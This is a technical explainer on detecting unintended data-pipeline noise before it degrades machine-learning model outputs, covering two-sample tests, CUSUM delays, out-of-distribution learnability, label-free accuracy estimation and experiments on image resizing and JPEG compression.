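# Whether Unintended Noise in Data Pipelines Can Be Detected Before It Affects Model Outputs

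## What enters a data pipeline without an attack, and when it could be caught

A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers train it on data such as photographs, posts or medical records, then run it on new data of the same sort to get an output, such as a category, a score or a stretch of text. A data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects, stores, converts and delivers this data for training or use. Nearly every step changes the data a little, usually on purpose. Problems arise when changes that nobody planned with the model in mind make its outputs worse. People often notice these changes only after the effects have built up, and it is not obvious how much earlier they could have noticed them.

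### A photograph and a post on their way to a model

A phone photograph that ends up in an image classifier's training set can already contain defects from the camera's sensor, which wears with age. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reviews methods that date a picture by the marks its camera has left on it, the best known of which are defective single pixels. A pixel fails between one shot and the next and stays broken for the life of the sensor, and the number of broken pixels grows roughly linearly. One study in the review found a rate of 0.035 defects per megapixel per month, or about eight a year on a 20-megapixel camera. This figure gives an order of magnitude at best, because other studies found different rates and Jöchl and Uhl's own measurements on eight cameras agreed only partly with the published formula.

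Eight bad pixels in 20 million probably don't matter for most pictures, but their effects can spread. Camera software works out the full colour of each pixel from its neighbours (demosaicing), which smears a defect over the pixels around it. Two defects within a block of 5 × 5 pixels can become a 16 × 16 blemish after demosaicing and JPEG compression. Defects are more noticeable in dim light, because the camera amplifies them along with the signal. One test found 34 noticeable defects at ISO 100 and 250 at ISO 1600. Fixed maps of bad pixels help, but *FixPix* (2023), a paper on repairing such pixels, points out that these maps miss defects that develop later.

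The phone then compresses the picture to save space. The app may compress it again on upload, and the code that loads it for the model shrinks it to a fixed number of pixels. Experiments on ordinary image distortions have measured how much such steps reduce a classifier's performance. Last, a person or another program attaches a label, such as "boot", which is meant to be the correct answer for that example but is sometimes wrong.

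Social media data can also change by accident before it reaches a model. The platform logs each post with a time and some facts about the author, and a new release of the app can change what those fields hold. Collectors may get only the sample that the platform provides. Users delete posts, so the same conversation collected in January and in June differs. Code that converts the data can introduce further errors. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021), in *JENGA*, a tool for testing how models cope with bad data, simulate common faults such as an á in place of an a because of a wrong text encoding, two swapped columns, or a duration in milliseconds where the model expects seconds. They also learned of a model whose training data and live data came from different cloud environments. The two code bases diverged by accident and introduced errors that were hard to detect. This is a training-serving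 mismatch, where the pipeline prepares data differently for training than for live use. Labels can vary as well, since people from different cultures read the same sentence differently.

Such accidents are rarely spread evenly across the data. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, used 398 public census tables to test whether the blank cells in a column could be predicted from the other columns. For 91% of the more than 1,100 columns with blanks, the predictions scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these patterns are presumably harmless, since a census has no reason to record an infant's occupation. But records often go missing systematically, and a model trained on the rest learns from a skewed sample.

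### Accident and attack

An unintended perturbation is a change in the data, of any size, that nobody made in order to harm the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a trained model misbehave. It does not cover design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists both intentional and unintended failures, and includes noisy or tilted images among the unintended ones. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act separates the two, with paragraph 4 covering resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in high-risk systems and paragraph 5 covering poisoning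 and adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The distinction between attacks and unintended noise matters for detection because a poisoner tries to get past the checks. Zhu and colleagues observe that poisoning methods typically keep their changes too subtle to notice, whereas noise from a compression setting is not designed to escape detection. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares methods for detecting changed data, relies on this difference. Its detectors first reduce each image to a few numbers, and one can construct a change in the images that leaves those numbers exactly the same. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that such a change may be exceedingly unlikely without an adversary.

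So far accidents look like an easier problem than attacks, but nobody announces them either, and an engineer who changes a default value may not know how the model uses it. An accident can also affect every record at once. In a poisoning experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues recount, malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed a model's dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half the patients, while the rest of the data stayed clean. A logging bug may leave no clean data, which some methods need. *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020), a system that filters bad rows out of tables, assumes that fewer than half the rows are corrupt. When every row is corrupt, none looks odd beside its neighbours, so someone has to compare today's data with data from an earlier period. A change that large may well stand out in that comparison.

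Small accidents are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues distinguish random noise, which many models tolerate in training, from systematic noise, which depends on values in the data and repeats. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the most damaging systematic pattern, and found that corrupting around 5% of the data in that pattern hurt performance severely, and far more than random errors did. This shows how much damage a 5% error can do, but because the program searched for the worst case, it doesn't show how often a real bug produces such a pattern.

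### Why the model answers anyway

Rabanser and colleagues write that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". Ordinary software, by contrast, often stops when its input is wrong. A compiler rejects a function call with the wrong type of input, and other faults trigger a warning while the program runs.

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers and, by multiplying and adding, computes one score per category. A last step commonly rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Any grid of the right size produces an answer, even one of grey static. The list of categories is fixed, and it includes one for broken files only if a developer added it.

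A well-meant repair can remove the only warning of a problem. Schelter and colleagues describe a model that used people's ages, which were missing from some live records. A software engineer who did not know the details of the model wrote code that filled the gaps with zero, the default integer value in many programming languages. Zero is a valid integer, so a data type check does not catch the error. The model then treated all these people as toddlers. This is a silent failure, one that triggers no error or alert and that people find by audit, complaint or chance.

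### Changed data and harmful change

Detecting a change requires reference data that count as normal, usually the training set or data from a period that the engineers trust. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistical make-up of the reference data and that of the new data, such as more dark pictures, fewer long posts, or a column that has suddenly filled with zeros. The standard tool for finding one is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. Its great advantage is that it can work on inputs alone, without labels. However, if a fault was already present in the reference data, it looks normal, and the test flags the data as shifted when the fault is repaired.

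Data shift all the time, and mostly nobody needs to care. What an operator wants to know about is harmful shift, the kind that makes the model's outputs worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give a usable definition. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss under normal conditions (for a simple classifier, its error rate), and let R̄ₜ be the average of its expected losses over all time steps from the start of deployment up to t. The shift is harmful once

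R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε,

where ε is the deterioration that the operator has decided to tolerate.

Measuring an error rate requires labels, which are scarce. The label for a loan, repaid or not, can arrive years after the model has scored the applicant, and many outputs never receive one. So people test for shifts in the input distribution and hope that shift coincides with harm to the model's outputs.

Changes in the data that are easy to detect often do little harm to a model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, reports four datasets, including one on hospital readmissions and one on credit default, on which five general-purpose detectors could all tell the new data from the reference data. They scored at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The model's accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm.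 That threshold depends partly on the size of the test sample (1,280 examples), and a bank might well care about a loss that the study counts as benign, such as four points. A simpler experiment by Schelter and colleagues supports the general point. They trained a model on clean data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then blanked out between 1% and 99% of the values in one column at a time. Blanks under type of employer made almost no difference, while blanks under marital status hurt the most.

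### Three moments at which someone could notice

Noise can first be caught before training, through data validation. This runs automatic checks on data before a model trains or runs on them, and a failed check can stop the training run. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta that compares summaries of each new portion of data to block retraining before accuracy falls. Almost every portion has some corrupt features, so the difficulty is deciding how much corruption should block retraining. The system must block often enough to keep broken models out of service, but not so often that the current model becomes outdated.

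Noise can next be caught when the model is in use but nobody has acted on its output. Liu and colleagues built Picket for this stage too. They call an input a victim if the model misclassifies it but would have classified its clean version correctly. Picket hides each column of an incoming row in turn, predicts it from the others and records the error. A second detector uses these errors and the row itself to flag the row if it looks like a victim; otherwise the model's prediction goes out. Checking single rows this way is more demanding than checking a day's data at once, as the industrial validation tools of the time did.

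After that, the outputs have already changed, and the problem can only be found through labels, complaints or an audit. Zhang and colleagues' monitor operates at this stage. Under their definition of harm, damage can accumulate before an alarm even in ideal conditions. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases for 100 days, and then a broken log raises its error rate to 25%. With a tolerance of five points, the running average passes 10% only on the 34th day after the break, even if every label arrives immediately. In practice, the monitor raises an alarm only when a cautious low estimate of the running average exceeds a cautious high estimate of the normal error rate by more than the tolerance. This keeps false alarms rare but lengthens the detection delay, which is the time or number of examples between the start of a change and the alert.

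Noise counts as caught "before" it affects outputs only if a check detects it before training or before anyone uses an output. In the second case, the model may already have computed a wrong answer, but the check must have held it back. An alert that arrives an hour after the answers went out is too late for those answers, but it may still be early enough for the next model if the faulty data have not yet entered a training set.

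### Counting right and wrong alerts

A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing that matters has changed. Engineers who run large websites have long had to balance false alarms against missed faults. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of guidance for them, defines the two usual measures. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, and recall is the share of significant events that produce an alert.

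Suppose a pipeline runs for 100 days and delivers harmful data on five of them. The alert system goes off on 20 days, including four of the five with harmful data.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad days | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Good days | 16 | 79 | 95 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Counting the days on which the system was right would be a poor substitute, because it was right on 83 days and a system that never raised an alarm would have been right on 95.

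Precision also depends on how rare bad days are. If only one day in 100 is bad, the same detector, which catches 80% of bad days and goes off on about 17% of good ones, has a precision below 5%. The engineer on duty can then expect about twenty false alarms for every real fault the detector catches.

Neither measure accounts for when an alert arrives, which is why Google lists detection time separately. If all four correct alerts in the table came in the evening, after the model had answered the day's requests, recall would still be 80%, but no bad day would have been caught before the outputs went out.

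## What statistical theory says can be detected

Some limits on detection are statistical, and better monitoring software cannot remove them. Distinguishing a small change from chance variation takes many records, and allowing fewer false alarms delays real alerts. Some faults leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data will reveal them.

### How many records a test needs

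The z-test, one of the simplest two-sample tests, compares the average of one column, such as post length, in n reference records and n new ones. The standard deviation (sd) is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Even if nothing has changed, the two averages differ by chance, and the sd of this difference is √(2/n) times the column's sd. The test raises an alarm when the difference is more than 1.96 times its own sd in either direction, which happens in 5% of cases when nothing has changed.

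Now suppose a fault moves the true average by d sd. In the test's own units, the expected difference is d√(n/2). Statisticians commonly ask for 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For that, the expected difference has to lie 0.84 units above the threshold, so

d√(n/2) = 1.96 + 0.84, which gives n ≈ 15.7/d².

The test therefore needs only 16 records per group to detect a fault that moves every record by one standard deviation. But many faults affect only some records. If 5% of records move by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.05 standard deviations and the test needs about 6,300 records per group. If 1% move, it needs about 157,000, because a fault five times rarer takes 25 times as much data. With 1,000 records per group, the test would catch the 5% fault only about one time in five.

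Suppose a model uses 20,000 features (input columns) and the operator tests each one at the 5% level. Even when nothing has changed, about 1,000 features raise a false alarm in every round. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.00025% per feature, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at 5% or less. The correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.71, and the number of records needed from 6,300 to about 25,000.

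| Share of records that move by one sd | Records per group, 1 feature | Records per group, 20,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 62 |
| 20% | 390 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 157,000 | 620,000 |

Testing 20,000 features instead of one requires four times the data, a modest increase for a company that logs millions of records a day. The correction for multiple tests is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as they often are.

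The figures also assume that records are independent, but posts by the same user are not. If each user contributes ten posts and any two of them correlate at 0.5, the required number of posts grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, from 6,300 to about 35,000. The z-test compares only averages, so it would miss a fault that doubled a column's spread without changing its average.

Faults that produce impossible values are much easier to catch. If a bug writes an age of −1 into 5% of records, a rule that forbids negative ages catches the first bad record, and 32 records have an 80% chance of including at least one. The 6,300 figure applies to faults whose values are all individually plausible.

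### How soon a running monitor can react

Most pipelines run continuously, and a test that runs every day at the 5% level gives a false alarm about every 20 days. The classic method for continuous monitoring is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Let f₀ be the probability density of normal data and f₁ the density after the fault. With each new observation xₜ, the score becomes

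Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]),

and the alarm goes off once the score reaches a threshold h. Observations that are more likely under the fault raise the score and the others lower it. The floor at zero matters because without it, a long quiet period would push the score far down, and a later fault would first have to make up the difference.

If a column has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean jumps from 0 to δ, CUSUM adds δxₜ − δ²/2 to its score for each observation xₜ. This term averages −δ²/2 before the fault, so the score keeps falling back to zero, and +δ²/2 afterwards, so the score climbs. The average climb per observation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old, a standard measure of how easily one can tell the two apart.

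The score takes about h/KL observations to reach the threshold. Setting h to ln γ guarantees an average run of at least γ observations between false alarms, which gives

delay ≈ ln γ / KL.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that for large γ no procedure can do substantially better in the worst case. If the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 observations, ln γ is about 9.2. The formula then gives a delay of about 18 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, where the KL divergence is 0.5, and about 1,840 observations for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, where the divergence is 0.005.

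The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and it overestimates the delay for small shifts. With h at 9.2 and a shift of 0.1 sd, the true run between false alarms is about two million observations, so the operator could use a lower threshold. David Siegmund's finer approximation gives a CUSUM with a true run of 10,000 a delay of roughly 600 observations for the small shift and 15 for the large one. By either calculation, small shifts take far longer to detect. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10/KL to the delay, or about 460 observations at 0.1 sd.

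How long a delay of 1,840 observations lasts depends on the traffic. A platform that logs a million posts a day reaches that number in under three minutes, while a hospital department with 20 scans a day takes three months.

CUSUM also requires f₁, and nobody knows in advance what a bug will do to the data. Suppose the operator tunes it for a shift of one sd, again with an average of 10,000 observations between false alarms, and the real shift is 0.1 sd. The procedure effectively subtracts half an sd from every observation, so the score still tends to fall after the fault and reaches the threshold only through random variation. By Siegmund's approximation, this takes about 2,800 observations, compared with 600 when CUSUM is tuned for the real shift. Running several versions tuned to different shifts helps but produces more false alarms.

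### Drift that the baseline follows

The calculations so far assume a sudden jump and fixed reference data. Comparing today's data with the recent past is a bad idea for gradual faults, although an operator may prefer it because real data change with the seasons and as a service grows.

Suppose the daily average of a feature varies by chance with an sd of 1, where "sd" now means day-to-day variation. The monitor compares today's value with the mean of the previous seven days and raises an alarm when they differ by more than three sd. Both numbers are noisy, so their difference has an sd of √(1 + 1/7), or about 1.07. Without any drift, the alarm goes off on about 0.5% of days.

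If the feature drifts upwards by 0.1 sd a day, the previous seven days lie 0.1 to 0.7 sd below today, or 0.4 sd on average. That gap stays the same because the baseline rises as fast as the feature, and the daily chance of an alarm increases only from about 0.5% to 0.8%. After 60 days the feature has moved by 6 sd, twice the alarm threshold. The operator can expect about 0.5 alarms in that time, against 0.3 with no drift, and so would have little reason to take an alarm seriously.

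A longer baseline window helps because it widens the gap. With a window of w days, the gap is 0.1 × (w + 1)/2 sd, so the window must be 59 days long for the gap to reach three sd.

A rolling baseline can also miss sudden faults. If the feature jumps by 2 sd and stays there, the gap between the feature and the baseline shrinks each day as faulty days enter the baseline. The monitor has roughly a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm during the first week. After that the baseline consists entirely of faulty data, so the faulty values no longer differ from it.

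A fixed baseline catches the slow drift. The gap after t days is then 0.1t sd, and an alarm is more likely than not by day 19, when the feature has moved by less than 2 sd. But the monitor reacts the same way if posts have become longer because fashions changed. By day 50 the alarm goes off almost every day, and it continues until somebody replaces the reference data. That person first has to decide that the newer data are sound, and can't determine this from the input distribution alone.

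### When only the right answers change

Labels are usually not yet available when a check could still hold back an output. Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that accuracy often can't be calculated without them.

In the extreme case, a fault doesn't alter the input distribution at all. Suppose a lender's pipeline joins two tables, and a bug attaches each applicant's complete record to the next applicant's request. The model receives the same mixture of real records as before, but each applicant gets a prediction based on someone else's record. If half of all applicants repay, a model that used to be wrong in 5% of cases is now wrong in 50%.

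No detector that uses only the inputs can find this fault, and the proof takes a few lines. Let φ(x₁, …, xₘ) be the probability that a detector raises an alarm after receiving m inputs. Its false alarm rate is the average of φ over inputs from the normal distribution P. Its detection rate is the average of φ over inputs from the distribution Q after the fault. If the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, these are averages of the same function over the same distribution, so

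detection rate = E_Q[φ] = E_P[φ] = false alarm rate.

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches the fault 5% of the time, however large m is. Using the model's outputs or its confidence instead doesn't help, because the model computes these from the inputs. (An engineer could still find the bug by checking that the applicant numbers in the two tables match, but that check uses information the model never receives.)

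Usually the inputs do change somewhat, and the operator wants to know how that affects accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out from labelled reference data and unlabelled new inputs if and only if the available knowledge fixes the probability of each label given each input in the new data. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the reference distribution and the distribution of new inputs, so sample size plays no role.

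Anyone who knows the inputs and the label probabilities can calculate a classifier's error rate. If what the operator knows doesn't determine the label probabilities, no method can do this for every classifier. Suppose two different sets of label probabilities, p and p′, both fit everything the operator knows. With two labels, 0 and 1, a classifier could answer 0 wherever p gives label 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower one. Its error rate is higher under p than under p′ by the average of |p(1|x) − p′(1|x)| over the new inputs. The operator's data are identical in both cases, so no method can return the right error rate for both.

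For example, a spam filter might flag every post that contains a link. In the reference data, half the posts are spam, and links appear in 80% of spam posts and 10% of other posts, so the filter is wrong 15% of the time. In the new data, the share of posts with links has risen from 45% to 66%.

If there is more spam, but spam and ordinary posts each look the same as before, the spam share must have risen to 80%, and the filter's error rate is 18%. If instead people are posting more links in general, and a post with a link is as likely to be spam as before, the error rate is 13.5%. The same change in the inputs raises the error rate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

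Garg and colleagues give a similar example with Gaussian data and conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Their claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong, because the rates are equal in perfectly symmetrical cases. However, one classifier for which the rates differ is enough to support the conclusion.

### Single inputs that do not belong

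A two-sample test evaluates a batch, but holding back one bad output requires checking a single input, which is the aim of out-of-distribution detection. The detector is trained only on normal examples and must then flag inputs that come from a different distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied whether any algorithm can do this reliably. They call the problem learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the number of normal examples grows, for every combination of normal and foreign data under consideration. Their foreign inputs belong to classes absent from training, such as a picture of a bird shown to a classifier of shoes. A recompressed photo of a boot still belongs to a training class, so the results apply to unintended noise only by analogy.

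Their central condition is that one rule must be best for both normal and foreign inputs. If α is the unknown share of foreign inputs, then for every α, the lowest achievable overall error must equal (1 − α) times the lowest achievable error on normal inputs plus α times the lowest achievable error on foreign inputs.

This condition fails when normal and foreign data overlap. Suppose 10% of normal photos are very dark, and a failed sensor produces photos that look just like them. A rule that flags dark photos catches every failure but wrongly flags 10% of normal photos, while a rule that flags nothing makes no errors on normal photos but misses every failure. The first rule makes fewer errors only when failures make up more than 1 in 11 photos, and training data without failures contain no information about that share. Fang and colleagues prove that, because of such overlap, detection is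 not learnable when the foreign data can be anything.

Testing photos in batches solves part of this problem. If failures make up 5% of the new photos, the share of dark ones rises from 10% to 14.5%, and a z-test with about 830 photos in each group has 80% power to detect the rise. The test still can't identify which dark photos came from the failed sensor, so the operator would have to hold back all of them or none.

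Fang and colleagues prove that even when normal and foreign data don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity. However, it is learnable for some restricted sets of problems, including image tasks where the foreign pictures clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends this work, with similar results for a measure that doesn't depend on the detector's threshold. In both papers, Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

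*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result, then shows that little is needed to avoid it. Even when the required sample size may differ from problem to problem, detection can fail if the only assumption is that normal and foreign inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of normal examples is compatible with infinitely many foreign distributions, including some that come arbitrarily close to the examples.

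But if normal and foreign inputs are always at least some fixed distance τ apart, a detector can accept any input closer than τ to a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the normal and foreign regions don't overlap and one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

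A file that decodes to grey static probably satisfies the distance assumption, but a mildly recompressed photo probably doesn't, because the reference photos already include some that an app has compressed twice.

### Assumptions that bring detection back

The spam example has a definite answer once the operator knows which kind of shift took place. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Garg and colleagues explain that one can then estimate the new error rate from the labelled reference data by weighting each example by pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), the frequency of its input in the new data divided by its frequency in the reference data. This also requires that every new input could have occurred in the reference data. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and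 the weights become pₜ(y)/pₛ(y). For the spam filter, these are 1.6 for spam and 0.4 for other posts, which gives the 18%.

Some data faults fit these assumptions better than others. Recompression is close to covariate shift as long as people can still recognise the object, although pictures with new compression marks may fall outside the range of the reference data. The software that replaced missing ages with zero violates the covariate shift assumption, because a record with age zero now belongs to an adult and the right answer for it has changed. A two-sample test would easily detect the extra zeros, but reweighting would give a wrong estimate of the harm.

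Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that relies on the model's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference examples below it equals the model's known error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new inputs below that threshold. They acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts, and the lender's faulty join is one of them. The join leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged, so the method would still estimate an error rate of 5%.

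Another method is to check whether models that do equally well on old data disagree on new data, since some of them must be wrong where they disagree. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called D3M, which samples many alternative predictions from a model whose last layer represents its own uncertainty and records the highest rate at which any sample disagrees with the model's main prediction. D3M repeats this on many batches of reference data to find the normal range, then raises an alarm when the rate for a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of the reference values.

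The guarantees apply to an idealised version with two labels, which searches all models that do well on the reference data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They depend on the rule linking inputs to correct labels staying the same, so they don't cover the faulty join. If that rule is also among the models searched, any real loss of accuracy shows up as increased disagreement, because the rule disagrees with the deployed model wherever the deployed model is wrong.

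Disagreement between the deployed model and the alternative can also grow without harm, because the deployed model may be right on the new inputs while the alternative is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues try to rule this out by requiring disagreement to grow by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on the reference data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event differs between old and new inputs. But disagreement between the two models is itself such an event, so its probability can grow by at most κ, and no actual shift can satisfy the condition. The theory therefore limits alarms when disagreement has not increased, but not when it has increased without harm.

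Under those conditions, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level α plus a term of order exp(−nε₀² + d). Here n is the number of labelled reference examples, ε₀ is a safety margin in the error rate, and d measures how flexible the class of models is. With 100,000 examples and a margin of one percentage point, nε₀² is only 10, so the bound is informative only for very simple models. A margin of five points raises nε₀² to 250, which is still far too small for a large neural network. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such networks, though D3M may still work on them.

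The number of new inputs needed for detection grows with 1/(ξ − 2ε_f)², where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement and ε_f is the deployed model's original error rate. If ξ is 20 points, a model with an original error of 8% needs about six times as many inputs as one with 5%, other things being equal. More data don't help if the good models could already disagree as much on the reference data as on the new data. In that case, the detection rate is at most on the order of the false alarm rate. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely.

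Labels remove most of these difficulties, and sometimes a few are enough. In the lender's case, suppose someone checks ten randomly chosen decisions and raises an alarm if at least three are wrong. At the normal error rate of 5%, the check would raise an alarm about 1% of the time, and at an error rate of 50%, about 95% of the time.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a few true labels in every round together with many unlabelled inputs. A second model labels the unlabelled inputs, and the method uses the true labels to correct its mistakes. Suppose the error rate is 8% when measured with the second model's labels on 1,000 unlabelled inputs. On 100 inputs with true labels, it is 9% by the second model's labels and 15% by the true ones. The second model's labels understate the error by six points, so the corrected estimate is 14%. On average, the corrected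 estimate equals the true error rate even if the second model is poor, though a poor model makes the estimate noisier.

The method guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level δ that the operator chooses, whatever sequence of shifts occurs. The guarantee requires the labelled examples to be a random sample of the round's data, which a lender doesn't have if it learns about repayment only from applicants it accepted.

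Zhang and colleagues also derive an approximate delay for the case where the harm is present from the first round. For the version that uses true labels only, it is

delay ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here δ is the share of the permitted false alarm probability used for monitoring the new data, Δ is the true error minus the alarm threshold, v is the variance of each round's estimate, and λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. With one label per round, δ at 20%, a true error of 50% and a threshold of 42%, the best choice of λ gives a delay of about 150 rounds. Raising the threshold to 46% halves Δ and increases the delay to about 560 rounds. Adding the second model's labels shortens the delay only if they track the true errors well enough, because they also widen the range of possible estimates the method has to allow for.

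Monitors that work without labels must rely on an assumption instead. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Schirmer and colleagues that counts how often a stand-in for the error, such as the model's uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. Its protection against false alarms holds only if the stand-in's wrong warnings during deployment don't outnumber its wrong warnings on the reference data plus the errors it misses during deployment. Checking this condition requires labels. Even when the condition holds, it protects only against false alarms, and the monitor would still miss the faulty join.

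The faulty join is easy to find once labels exist. If repayment takes two years to observe, the guarantee of prediction-powered monitoring applies to decisions the lender made two years ago.

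## Experiments on ordinary image distortions

Image pipelines have an advantage over many others because the code that changes a picture is often still available, and an engineer can rerun it on a picture whose correct result is known. This test takes minutes and needs no labels. It doesn't work for a photo that someone else compressed on another platform, so engineers can use only statistical comparisons there.

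### Resizing

The loading code shrinks photos to a fixed size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. Suppose a picture of thin vertical stripes has pixel columns that alternate between 0 (black) and 255 (white), starting with black. The simplest way to halve its width is to keep every second column, which produces an all-black picture if the code starts at column 1 and an all-white one if it starts at column 2. Averaging each pair of neighbouring columns instead gives (0 + 255)/2 = 127.5 everywhere, an even grey that is roughly how the stripes look from a distance.

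The false black is an example of aliasing, where detail too fine for the smaller picture appears in it as something the original didn't contain. To prevent this, the software has to blur the picture before dropping pixels, and the blur has to be wider the more the picture shrinks. When the picture shrinks by a factor of eight, each new pixel stands for eight old ones in each direction, so a function that always averages the nearest two ignores the other six.

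Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that the imaging library Pillow correctly widened the blur when shrinking images, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. All four offer a method called "bilinear", so switching libraries can change the data even if the setting stays the same.

Their study concerned the scoring of image generators. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), feeds a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones to a fixed neural network and compares the features that come out. If the features have means μ and μ̂ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ̂, then

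FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½).

Identical sets score 0, and lower scores are better. Parmar and colleagues shrank the same real face photos from 1,024 to 299 pixels with different functions and compared each result with Pillow's bicubic version. They then used the same functions to shrink faces generated by StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time, and compared each result with real photos resized with Pillow bicubic.

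| Resizing function | Same real photos, FID | Same real photos, typical pixel difference (out of 255) | Generated faces, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 0 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 1.3 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 3.3 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 3.3 | 7.45 |
| Keeping single pixels | 7.43 | 4.5 | 10.67 |

A difference of three grey levels is hard to see in a photo, but it changed the score by more than the gap between real and generated faces. Someone who saw 7.45 instead of 2.98 would probably have attributed the higher score to the generator. The pixel differences are root-mean-square values converted from the study's signal-to-noise ratios.

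The error can also improve the score. When both the real and the generated pictures went through PyTorch's function, the score fell from 2.98 to 2.75, presumably because aliasing destroyed some of the detail that distinguished them. An alarm triggered only by a worsening score would not have detected this.

Engineers can check resizing directly by storing a test image with its correct output and running the image through the loading code after every software change. The test image has to suit the fault. Every function in the table would pass a test that used a plain grey picture. The alternating stripes expose code that keeps single columns, but they miss a bilinear function that averages the two middle columns of each group, because it returns the correct 127.5. A picture with one white column in every eight is better. Shrunk by a factor of eight, it should come out at about 32, but a function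 that reads only two of the eight columns returns either 0 or 127.5.

### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. The encoder separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. Finally, it divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a strength of 23 is stored as 2 and comes back as 20, while a strength of 4 comes back as 0, so that pattern vanishes. A lower quality setting means larger steps. Even quality 100 loses some information, because it still rounds the strengths to whole numbers.

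Compressing the picture again with the same rounding steps does little further damage, because a value already rounded to 20 stays 20. A different step, such as 7, would change it to 21. If an app crops or resizes the picture between compressions, the block boundaries fall in new places and the second compression rounds a new set of values.

The block marks are easier to see at lower quality settings. *RECAP* (2026), a study of vision-language models, describes them as pronounced at quality 10, subtle at 30 and close to imperceptible at 70. Parmar and colleagues saved face photos of 256 × 256 pixels at quality 75, Pillow's default. The copies looked the same as the originals but had an FID of about 21 against them, seven times StyleGAN2's score. FID measures differences in a network's features, so this result doesn't show that a classifier would give wrong answers on the copies.

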